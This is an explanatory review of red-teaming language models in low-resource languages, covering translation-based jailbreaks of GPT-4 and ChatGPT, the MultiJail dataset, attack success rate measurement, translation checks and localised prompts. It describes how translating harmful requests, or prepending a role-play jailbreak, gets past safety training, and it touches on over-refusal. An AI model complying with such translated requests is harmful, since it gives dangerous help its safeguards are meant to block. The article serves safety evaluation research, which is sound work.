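# Red-teaming language models in low-resource languages: how test prompts are made and what the results measure

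## Red-teaming, low-resource languages and the two risks being tested

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. For AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it as a structured search for flaws, including unwanted behaviour and openings for misuse, often using adversarial methods. The usual way to red-team a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is to send it requests it should refuse and count how often it complies.

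Most of this work has been in English. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 207 safety studies and found only 18 that meaningfully tested low-resource languages, meaning languages with little digital text or few language tools. The gap matters because a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in another language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) got harmful answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for under 1% of their English requests, and for 79% once they could try each request in four low-resource languages. Such a figure depends on the model's safety, but also on how well the requests kept their meaning in translation, whether the model understood them, and whose behaviour the testers meant to imitate.

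### Safety training, jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A language model learns languages and learns to refuse requests at different stages. During pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and gains some ability in the languages the text contains. Developers then train it further on much smaller sets of examples. Some are good answers and refusals for the model to copy. Others are used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Safety training is the part of this further training that deals with harmful requests. Companies may also add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers.

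A jailbreak is an attempt to get round these safeguards. NIST classes it as an attack by the system's own user, through prompts intended to circumvent limits on the output. Some jailbreaks put the request in a role-play or a code, while Yong and colleagues changed only the language. Because the definition requires intention, a person who asks an innocent question in Hausa and gets a dangerous answer has not carried out a jailbreak.

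Testers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer. A judge, either a person or another model, labels each answer. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the MultiJail dataset, sorted answers into unsafe, safe and invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). A low ASR does not show that the model refused, because some answers may be invalid. The refusal rate, the share of prompts that the model declines to answer, must therefore be counted separately. The cross-lingual safety gap is the ASR in another language minus the English ASR.

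An ASR depends largely on the tester's choices, not only on the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an estimate of a probability that is defined only once the tester has decided what counts as success, which harmful goals to include and what the attacker may do. The number of tries is the clearest example. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p is 1% and K is 392. The 392 comes from a real comparison in which one jailbreak method had that many tries at each prompt and its rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 prompts without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and drew 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success.

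### Which languages are low-resource

Researchers have no agreed definition of "low-resource" languages. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers on language technology and found four overlapping ideas behind the label: social and political disadvantage, a shortage of people and devices, a shortage of data and tools, and the speakers' lack of say in what gets built. Data was the most common criterion, though the papers differed on which kind of data had to be missing.

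Safety studies often classify languages by how much raw text is available. Deng and colleagues use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pre-training. They call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. This measure is easy to apply and closely related to the models' training data, but it measures only the volume of text.

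In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) added a second measure. They counted Wikipedia pages, as a stand-in for raw text, and labelled datasets in two large catalogues, and sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes.

| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
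| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Bengali, Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, give Bengali about 230 million native speakers, and Deng and colleagues give it 285 million, yet both papers list it as low-resource. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) puts Belarusian, with 5.1 million native speakers, in a higher resource class (class 3) than Yoruba, with 47 million (class 2).

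Mustafa and Wu distinguish three kinds of scarcity in low-resource languages. Data scarcity is too little text, evaluation scarcity is the absence of tests for the language, and institutional scarcity is too few research groups and annotators to build those tests. Bengali has too little data but already has its own safety benchmarks, while the languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa have almost none.

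A study's result can depend on which languages it counts as low-resource. Yong and colleagues count Bengali as mid-resource, while Deng and colleagues count it as low-resource. Deng and colleagues report that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of prompts in their three low-resource languages and 11.3% in their three medium-resource ones. The rate for Bengali alone was 28.3%. If Bengali were moved to the medium-resource group, the order would reverse, with rates of about 15.6% for medium-resource languages and about 8.3% for low-resource ones. The choice of definition also affects claims about how many people are at risk. Yong and colleagues cite 1.2 billion speakers of low-resource languages, whereas classes 0 to 2 in the table add up to 2.3 billion.

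### Why refusal may not carry over

According to Mustafa and Wu, the problem arises because pre-training covers many languages, while developers do most safety training in English. A model can then learn to answer in a language without learning to refuse harmful requests in it. Yong and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier work in which RLHF cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. Reward models may be part of the reason. Lucas and colleagues report that these models pick the better answer only 49–50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance, so they provide almost no useful signal for RLHF in those languages.

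None of this shows why a model answers a particular harmful request in, say, Amharic. It may not understand the request. GPT-4, for example, sometimes took "script" in a request for hacking code to mean a theatre script. But a model that completely misunderstands a harmful request will seldom give useful help with it, so poor understanding often lowers the ASR. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that comprehension and harm tended to rise together among six open-weight models. Partial understanding is more dangerous, since the model may understand the request well enough to answer it without recognizing the harm.

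A model may also understand the words without treating them as harmful. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), models understood derogatory speech less well in Bengali than in English, but repeated the offensive terms at the same 93% rate in both languages.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that a model may also detect the harm and answer anyway. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers then looked at the models' activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt. They averaged the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages to get a "harmfulness direction", then scored each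 new prompt by how far it lay along that direction. In most languages, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one in more than 85% of random pairs, even where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, often below the level at which the models start to refuse. When the researchers artificially strengthened the direction, the models refused many of the harmful prompts they had not refused before.

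Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a related method in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They computed how much of the English harmful-minus-harmless difference was reproduced in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Across three models, the share was below 10% for 11 of the 12 model-language pairs, and some values were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

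These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Oppong and colleagues measured the strength of the signal, while Aziz and colleagues tested whether it still ranks prompts correctly, which even a weak signal can do. The negative values are harder to reconcile, although the two groups used different reference languages and different layers of the models. Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence about behaviour, because they altered the signal and saw refusals change, whereas Oppong and colleagues did not examine the models' answers. But the account from Aziz and colleagues does not cover every language, because Ivanova found that harmful and harmless prompts were poorly separated inside another model in Bashkir and Tajik. All of these models are small, and the results may differ in the largest commercial systems.

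### The translating attacker and the ordinary speaker

Deng and colleagues distinguished an "intentional" case, in which someone exploits a language to defeat the safeguards, from an "unintentional" one, in which a person writes in their own language and gets an unsafe answer. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) keeps the same division. The reason for choosing the language separates the two risks more cleanly than intention does. A person who wants to stir up hatred among Hausa speakers means harm, but writes in Hausa because the audience reads it, not to defeat the safeguards.

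The translating attacker uses a language only because the safeguards may be weaker in it. Yong and colleagues simulated this attack by putting English requests through Google Translate, sending the results to GPT-4 and translating the answers back. The service cost two US cents per 1,000 characters and covered 77 low-resource languages, none of which the attacker needs to know. Machine-translated prompts, mistakes included, are the right test material for this risk because they are what such an attacker would send. The success rate should count a request as successful if it works in any available language, since each language is another try, as in the formula for repeated tries. Zulu alone worked for 53% of requests, and the four languages together worked for 79%. The answer must also still be useful after it is translated back into English.

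An ordinary speaker has no such choice of language. A Javanese speaker needs to know the ASR in Javanese for prompts that Javanese speakers would write, and an average over ten languages is a poor guide to that. Their prompts concern local people, laws and disputes, and so do many of the harms. Lucas and colleagues write that English-trained systems often fail to recognise harms such as caste slurs in South Asia and ethnic targeting in East Africa. They also describe a model mistaking an ordinary question about Muslim religious practice for extremism. A test on behalf of ordinary speakers therefore needs to report the rate of over-refusal, the refusal of requests that are safe to answer, alongside the ASR. Over-refusal matters little to an attacker who can switch to another language.

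Studies do not always separate the two risks. To test the unintentional one, Deng and colleagues took 315 English prompts, most of them from a red-teaming dataset made by the AI company Anthropic, and had native speakers translate them. They concluded that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to come across harmful content by accident. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because it measured how often a model complies with hostile questions translated from English into good Bengali, Swahili or Javanese. The real rate of accidents could be much lower, because few people ask such questions, or higher for local harms that the English prompts do not cover.

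### Translated, localised and native-authored prompts

Testers have three main ways to get a prompt in the target language. Suppose the seed prompt, the English original, is a harmless question about what to cook cheaply for ten people at Thanksgiving. A translated prompt asks the same question in Bengali, Thanksgiving included. The grammar may be perfect, but hardly anyone in Dhaka would ask it. A localised prompt changes the references to fit the setting, making the meal for Eid and the budget in taka. A native-authored prompt is written in Bengali from the start, with no English original. A Bengali speaker in Dhaka might write, "The gas pressure is low again and my in-laws are coming for iftar. What can I have ready in half an hour?"

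Localised prompts only partly resemble natural use. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a procedure that turns an English seed into a template with blanks, has the template translated, and fills the blanks first with generic items and then with local ones. Translating the seed would not have produced the local items, but the scenario and the harmful purpose still come from the English seed. A harm that no English seed describes can enter the test only if someone who knows about it writes it down.

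That omission hardly matters when testing what an attacker can do by translating prompts, so translated prompts are enough for that purpose, but it can hide the harms most specific to ordinary speakers' setting. Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 25 mix native, translated and machine-generated text, 8 consist wholly of native-authored material, and 2 consist wholly of translations from English.

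## Translating English prompts and checking the translations

A translated red-teaming test begins with a list of harmful requests in English. The testers translate each request, check that the translation has the same meaning, send it to the model and label the answer. A mistake at any of these steps can raise or lower the attack success rate even if the model's safety stays the same.

### Choosing and translating the seeds

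Most testers take their seed prompts from an existing English collection. Yong and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of 520 unsafe instructions. For MultiJail, Deng and colleagues took 15 prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and added 300 from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, keeping only the opening sentence of each conversation. Some of the resulting seeds look harmless. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful each MultiJail seed looked in English, and it rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless. One of them asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Answering this question is not a safety failure in any language, so testers need to check the seeds before translating them.

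Machine translation is the cheapest way to translate the seeds, and it is what an attacker translating prompts would use. For other purposes, testers want prompts that keep the original meaning, and many use human translators. For *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), two native speakers translated 363 scenarios into Mexican Spanish and a third person reviewed the translations. Spanish is not a low-resource language, but the paper's reasons for avoiding machine translation apply to other languages too. Machine translation tends to alter idiomatic and indirect language, which role-play and persuasion attacks depend on. Commercial translation services may also filter some kinds of harmful text more strictly than others, and testers cannot control this.

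Human translators can also distort a prompt, most obviously by toning down unpleasant content. Under the guidelines for *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, translators must not remove or soften harmful intent, and must flag any phrase they cannot translate. They must also keep the English prompts' mix of commands, rhetorical questions and unfinished phrases.

A compromise is to translate by machine and have people correct the output. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used Google Translate to translate 440 harmful prompts into eight languages, including Irish and Tagalog. Native speakers then read every prompt and rewrote those whose meaning had changed. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, translated 280 prompts into Hindi, Assamese, Marathi, Kannada and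 Gujarati with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, and had students fluent in each language compare the output with the English. For *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, annotators also checked whether translation had turned a safe prompt into an unsafe one or the reverse. Correction costs less than translating from scratch, but correctors start from the machine's output and may keep English phrasing that a native speaker would not have chosen.

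### When the translator refuses

Language models can translate many low-resource languages, but a model with safety training may refuse to translate a harmful text, as it would refuse to write one. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports such refusals from Llama 3 on toxic text. A pipeline with a dedicated translation system refused less often in every language tested. Hawkins and colleagues got so many refusals in early trials that they used Google Translate instead. *CultureGuard* (2025), which presents a multilingual guard model, uses Google's cloud translation service for the same reason.

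Whether a model refuses to translate a sentence can depend on the target language. *MultiSlav* (2025) describes an English sentence about an exploding apartment that was translated into Polish but triggered the content filter when the target was Czech. The sentence came from a general translation benchmark, where GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations and PaLM-2, a Google model, for 0.12%. The blocked sentences all touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives and sex, as nearly every sentence in a red-teaming set does. If testers drop the prompts that the translator refuses, they end up with different prompts in different languages, and the missing ones are probably the most explicit.

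A translation model's refusal does more damage if nobody notices it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used language models to translate English prompts for training a guard model in 46 languages. One model refused in Swahili, and its refusal was saved as the translation because the filter looked only for English refusal phrases. In a red-teaming test, the target model would have received that refusal as its prompt, and its harmless reply would have counted as safe behaviour.

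The developers then used embeddings to compare every output with 16 standard refusals. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, even in different languages. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so a cutoff of 0.72 separated them well. Another filter removed translations that had turned into repeated words, which affected more than 27% of one model's Yoruba output.

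Their third check, which asked a second model whether each translation had kept the harmful request, was less successful. In an Amharic trial, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate. The developers turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. A language model can therefore be unreliable at checking translations in the languages where machine translation most needs checking.

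### Checking a sample, then running the test

Hawkins and colleagues had a native speaker read every prompt, but few projects do this. More often, someone reads a sample. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), an annotator proofread 100 randomly chosen prompts translated by Google Translate, with an average agreement of about 97% across the languages. For *IndicSafe*, reviewers read 50 to 100 prompts in each language, marking each "OK" or "REPLACE". According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), the machine translations in XSafety, a benchmark of 2,800 queries in ten languages, were corrected in two rounds of professional proofreading. A random 10% was then inspected, and more than 99% of it passed.

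Checking a sample of translations gives only a rough estimate of how many are correct in the whole set. If 97 of 100 sampled prompts in a language are correct, the share in the whole set could plausibly be from 92% to 99%. An average across languages can also hide poor translations in one of them. A pass rate means little unless the testers say how serious an error must be for a prompt to fail.

When sending the prompts to the model, Yong et al. and Deng et al. set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and took one answer per prompt. If the judges cannot read the language, the testers must also translate the answers into English, which can introduce new errors. Hawkins et al. had native speakers check 100 of these translations in each language. Between 91% and 99% were accurate in six of the languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. Hawkins et al. argue that a rough translation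 is usually enough to tell whether a model complied. That is plausible for a plain refusal or a full set of instructions, but less so for an answer that was partly incoherent before translation.

### The 79% result for GPT-4

Yong and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 in twelve languages, using machine-translated prompts that they did not correct. Human annotators labeled each answer as engaging with the harmful request, refusing it, or unclear. Unclear answers included nonsense and replies that neither helped nor refused.

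| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| **Any of these four low-resource languages** | **79.0%** | | |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hebrew | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| Ukrainian | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
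| **Any of these four mid-resource languages** | **21.9%** | | |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| Mandarin | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| **Any of these four high-resource languages** | **11.0%** | | |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The combined ASR for the four low-resource languages, 79%, is far above their average of 35% because a prompt counts as a success if it works in any of the four. If four languages each have an ASR of 20% and success in one is independent of success in the others, a prompt fails in all four with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the combined rate is 59%. The combined rate would be 20% if the same prompts succeeded in every language, and 80% if no prompt succeeded in more than one. In Yong and colleagues' data, the combined rate for the low-resource group would have been about 84% if successes had been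 independent. The actual figure was slightly lower because prompts that failed in one language tended to fail in the others.

The other two groups also had four tries per prompt, so their rates can fairly be compared with the combined rate. The comparison with English is less fair because each English prompt had only one try, but even Zulu alone, with one try per prompt, had a far higher rate than English.

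The ASR was lower in Hmong because two-thirds of GPT-4's answers were unclear, not because its safeguards were stronger. GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of the Hmong prompts, a smaller share than in any other language. The unclear answers often just named the language or translated the prompt into English. Excluding the unclear answers, 86% of answers were harmful in Hmong and 76% in Zulu. Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether the unclear answers came from bad translations or from GPT-4's weak command of the languages. They recommended that later studies use human translations or prompts from native speakers.

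### MultiJail and its first results

In a small initial trial, Deng and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the 15 prompts from the GPT-4 report into 30 languages, then sent them to ChatGPT. On average, about 11% of answers were unsafe in the high-resource languages, compared with 55% in the low-resource ones. With 15 prompts, a single answer changes a language's rate by almost seven percentage points.

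Native speakers took over the translation for the full dataset to avoid translation noise, and a separate group of them checked a random subset, with a target pass rate above 97%. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

| Language | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Italian | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Vietnamese | 7.9% | 4.8% |
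| Arabic | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Korean | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Thai | 18.1% | 5.1% |
| Bengali | 28.3% | 12.7% |
| Swahili | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Javanese | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| **Average without English** | **10.2%** | **6.0%** |
| **Any of the nine languages** | **44.8%** | **27.3%** |

In the low-resource languages, ChatGPT's average attack success rate fell from 55% in the trial to 15% on the full set. The translations and some of the languages had changed, and so had the English prompts. People had written the 15 trial prompts specifically to get past safeguards, while most of the 300 added later were opening lines from conversations. An attack success rate for "low-resource languages" can therefore depend heavily on which English prompts the testers started from.

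Here too, the rate is higher when a prompt counts as successful if it works in any of several languages. Counted this way across all nine languages, ChatGPT's rate was more than four times its average. With only the low-resource languages, the rate was 35.2% for ChatGPT and 22.9% for GPT-4.

Deng and colleagues also ran the test with a jailbreak, an English role-play instruction from a public website, in front of each translated prompt. ChatGPT's average over the nine languages rose to 80.9% and GPT-4's to 40.7%. Most of this rise came from the jailbreak, since the English prompts with the same instruction reached 72.1% and 28.3%. When the researchers also used Google Translate to translate the instruction into the target language, ChatGPT's average fell to 58.7%, with the largest drops in the low-resource languages. They suggest that the model did not fully understand the long instruction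 in those languages, but mistakes in the machine translation could have had the same effect.

Later readers have sometimes confused the two sets of results. MultiJail's unsafe rate of 83.5% for Swahili was measured with the English jailbreak added to the prompts. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, compare that figure with their own much lower rates from translated prompts and conclude that translation alone works less well than it did in 2023. But ChatGPT's rate for the Swahili prompts alone was 7.9%, below the 13% that they measured for one newer model, DeepSeek-V3. Safeguards may well have improved since 2023, but this comparison is not evidence that they have.

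### Scoring a translation by translating it back

Testers who cannot read the target language often check a prompt by translating it back into English and comparing the result with the seed prompt (back-translation). Marx and Dunaiski did this with Google Translate for prompts in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa, and scored the match with three standard measures.

BLEU counts exact matches of words and phrases. Let p₁ be the share of single words in the back-translation that also occur in the seed, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. Then

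BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B lowers the score if the back-translation is shorter than the seed and is otherwise 1. METEOR pairs up the words of the two sentences, accepts synonyms and words with the same stem, and takes account of word order. BERTScore uses a language model called BERT to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and measures how close the two sets of numbers are. All three normally run from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one.

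None of these scores directly measures whether a request has kept its purpose. Suppose the seed "How do I change a flat tyre" comes back as "How can I replace a punctured tyre". The meaning is intact, but the BLEU score is zero because the sentences share no two consecutive words. If "Is it safe to mix these two medicines" comes back as "Is it safe to buy these two medicines", one changed word has made it a different question, yet the BLEU score is 0.50, the same as the average that Marx and Dunaiski report for their isiZulu prompts. METEOR and BERTScore give the tyre question a more sensible score, but they can also give a high score to a sentence with one crucial word wrong.

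A more basic problem is that translating back into English can undo an error made in the first translation, so the check misses it. If a system translates "break a leg" word for word, an actor reading the result in another language may take it as a wish for an injury. Translated back word for word, it becomes "break a leg" again and gets a perfect score. English words that the system failed to translate will also usually come back unchanged, and a reviewer for Hawkins and colleagues found many of these in a Hindi translation of their training data. Using a different system to translate back reduces the risk, though two systems that learned from the same small supply of text may make the same mistakes.

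Translating back into English can also introduce errors, so a well-translated prompt can get a bad score. Back-translation is therefore better for finding prompts to recheck than for confirming that the rest are correct.

### What a quality filter does to the sample

Marx and Dunaiski used the scores to choose which prompts to test. For each language and each measure they set a threshold τ:

τ = μ + σ

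Here μ is the mean score for that language and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. To be kept, a prompt had to exceed the threshold on all three measures. This left 47 of MultiJail's 315 single-turn prompts and 55 of the 537 conversations in a second dataset, in which people had jailbroken a model over several turns.

The threshold is strict by design. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of prompts score more than one standard deviation above the mean on a single measure, and requiring the same on two more measures can only lower that share. The filter kept 15% of the single-turn prompts and 10% of the conversations.

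The threshold for a "high-quality" translation was also relative to the other translations in the same language. The filter would discard most translations even if all of them were excellent, and it would keep some even if all of them were poor. The average BLEU score was 0.67 in Afrikaans and 0.48 in isiXhosa, and the thresholds ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 across languages. A prompt with the average Afrikaans score was discarded, although the same score would have passed in the language with the lowest threshold.

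More seriously, the filter probably kept the plainest requests and removed many of those in which translation makes a difference. Short, literal sentences in common words usually keep their meaning when translated into another language and back, but slang, idiom and elaborate role-play usually do not. If slang is more common in some kinds of harm, such as drugs or theft, the mixture of harms will have changed too. Comparing the English ASR of the kept and discarded prompts would show whether the kept ones were unusually easy or hard for the models to refuse. Without that comparison, a rate from the 47 kept prompts can't be taken as a rate for MultiJail as a whole.

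The small sample adds further uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3's 13% rate in Swahili comes from about six harmful answers, and the true rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be between 6% and 26%.

Results from the filtered prompts may be a fair guide to what a careful attacker using translation could do, since an attacker can back-translate prompts without knowing the language and send only those that keep their meaning. They are a worse guide to the risk for ordinary speakers, who have no reason to prefer sentences that translate neatly into English.

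### The native-speaker audit of MultiJail

In Zhang and colleagues' check of MultiJail, three native speakers, one each for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, compared all 315 translations in their language with the English, 945 pairs in total. They rated each translation from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent), with instructions to judge only the translation and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

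They gave 40 pairs a 1 or a 2 because errors had changed or obscured the meaning. Another 66 had noticeable problems, but the request was still recognisable. Together, the two groups made up 106 pairs, or 11%. This surprised the researchers because native speakers were supposed to have translated the dataset.

The Bengali version of a question about how to hot-wire a car translated "hot-wire" as "warm". Another Bengali prompt asked about selling medicine to children, where the English asked about selling them drugs. A Chinese prompt asked about secretly drinking someone's drink instead of drugging it. Back-translation would probably reveal the errors in the car and drink prompts. It could easily miss the medicine error, because "drug" is also a normal English translation of the Bengali word for medicine, so the English sentence may come back unchanged.

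The request was recognisable in 96% of the audited prompts, but only 89% had no more than minor flaws, so how far the audit contradicts Deng and colleagues' 97% target depends on which standard is used. Each language had only one rater, so it is not known how often a second would have agreed. Bengali was the only low-resource language audited, and the Swahili and Javanese translations have had no comparable check.

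A garbled prompt tends to lower the ASR, but a mistranslation can also raise it. If the translation makes the request milder, the model may answer it, and a judge may still label the answer harmful. Across the models Zhang and colleagues tested, only 43% of the answers to the Bengali car question counted as safe. Mistranslation cannot fully explain this, because the same question was also unusually likely to get an unsafe answer in Thai, and the Thai version is not among the six severe mistranslations the researchers list. The English word "hot-wire" may trigger refusals more strongly than its equivalents in other languages.

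### Does translation quality explain the results?

Two of these studies correlate different things and seem to reach opposite conclusions about translation quality. Marx and Dunaiski call it "the critical factor" in whether a jailbreak succeeds, and report a correlation of 0.92 between BLEU scores and success. Zhang and colleagues find that it explains about 1% of the variation in the effects they studied.

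Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much more likely each prompt was to get an unsafe answer in a given language than expected from the prompt's difficulty in English, the language's general difficulty and the safety of the models tested. To see whether worse translations had larger leftover effects, they calculated the rank correlation between these effects and automatic translation scores separately for each of nine languages, with 315 prompts per language (2,835 in total). The correlations averaged about −0.10, and a correlation of that size accounts for about 1% of the variation. When they used native speakers' ratings instead of automatic scores, the correlation over the 945 rated pairs was −0.01.

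Marx and Dunaiski give the correlation for their automated multi-turn tests but do not say how many points they used. They probably used averages for whole languages rather than individual conversations. Each conversation either succeeds or fails, and the correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a score that follows a bell curve cannot exceed about 0.80. Correlating the four published language averages for translation quality and success gives 0.87 for BLEU, 0.87 for METEOR and 0.94 for BERTScore, close to the values in the paper but not identical. With only four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

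A separate data point for each model in each language would still cover only four languages, which differ in more than translation quality. Afrikaans makes up about 0.0095% of Common Crawl, isiZulu 0.0011% and isiXhosa 0.0007%. When a language has little text online, both Google Translate and the model under test have less training data. The isiZulu and isiXhosa conversations had lower success rates and more irrelevant or meaningless answers, which could result from bad prompts, the models' poor command of the language, or both. Marx and Dunaiski also had native speakers correct the opening prompts and continue the conversations themselves. This raised success in both languages, but the speakers also adapted their later messages to the model's replies, so the increase can't be attributed to better translation alone.

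The 1% figure also has limits. Zhang and colleagues' model has a separate term for the general difficulty of each language. If all the translations into a language were equally bad, the impact would appear in that term and not in the prompt-specific effects. Their result therefore cannot rule out the pattern that Marx and Dunaiski describe, in which whole languages have worse translations and lower success. The automatic quality scores were also noisy, which makes any real relationship look weaker. Their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. And since 89% of the rated translations were good, there were few bad ones to compare them with.

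Badly translated prompts, those rated 1 or 2, had an average leftover effect of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for prompts rated 4 or 5. Severe mistranslations were also about three times as common among the prompts with the most extreme effects as chance would predict. An error rate of a few per cent can therefore leave a language's average almost unchanged and still mislead anyone who looks at individual prompts, or at a category of harm with only a few prompts.

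The studies' results also conflict. Marx and Dunaiski found that better translation went with more successful attacks, while Zhang and colleagues found that it went with slightly safer answers. Both can be true if very bad translations produce nonsense while moderately bad ones disguise the harm.

A cleaner test would give the same model good and bad translations of the same prompts in the same language. Deng and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023, when they replaced MultiJail's human translations with machine translations and tested ChatGPT again. The average unsafe rate rose from 10.2% to 11.2%, about 27 more unsafe answers out of 2,835. This difference is small, but some of the human translations were also faulty, and errors that raised the rate may have offset others that lowered it.

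## Adapting translated prompts to a local setting

Even a perfect Khmer translation of a question about the Internal Revenue Service is still about the American tax office, so testers interested in ordinary speakers may adapt their prompts to the local setting. In one 2026 comparison, localised prompts got fewer harmful answers from most models, but in another from the same year they got more from every model. Much of the difference seems to come from how heavily each method rewrote the prompts.

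### What a literal translation leaves behind

Laws are harder to adapt for than the names of offices, because moving a request to another country can change whether it is harmful. *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flag burning, which some countries protect as free speech and others punish as a crime. A translated prompt about flag burning keeps the label the English testers gave it, whatever the local law. Guard models can have the same problem. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues) notes that many of them rely on machine-translated English data, which often misses regional and cultural nuances in Southeast Asia.

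Insults depend even more on local knowledge. In a Korean example from *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), a study of hate-speech moderation, a comment calls the pop group Brave Girls feminist idols. The words don't look abusive, but the comment is labeled "offensive". To see why, a reader has to know that some critics had accused a convenience-store chain of putting a feminist symbol in a poster, and that people linked the group with feminism. Translating an English list of slurs would not produce this comment. Idioms can fail in a similar way. For example, "plead the Fifth" refers to an amendment to the US Constitution, which doesn't apply in South Korea.

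The most careful way to localise a prompt is by hand. For *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a Korean and English test of national security risks, native Korean speakers directly translated the prompts that did not depend on culture. For the rest, they identified the American references, translated the prompt, substituted comparable Korean references, and checked the result by translating it back into English. They worked on 1,235 pairs of harmful and benign prompts and could not use AI tools to write or evaluate them. Back-translation is harder to interpret here than for a literal translation, because the reviewer must distinguish intended changes from accidental ones.

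Other projects use a language model for part of this work. For *KSAFE-MM* (2026), which tests models on Korean text and images, a language model suggests Korean equivalents, such as the Silla royal tombs, for the cultural phrases in an English prompt before translation. The developers also edit the accompanying images to match.

### MSafeTemp: replacing the harmful phrases

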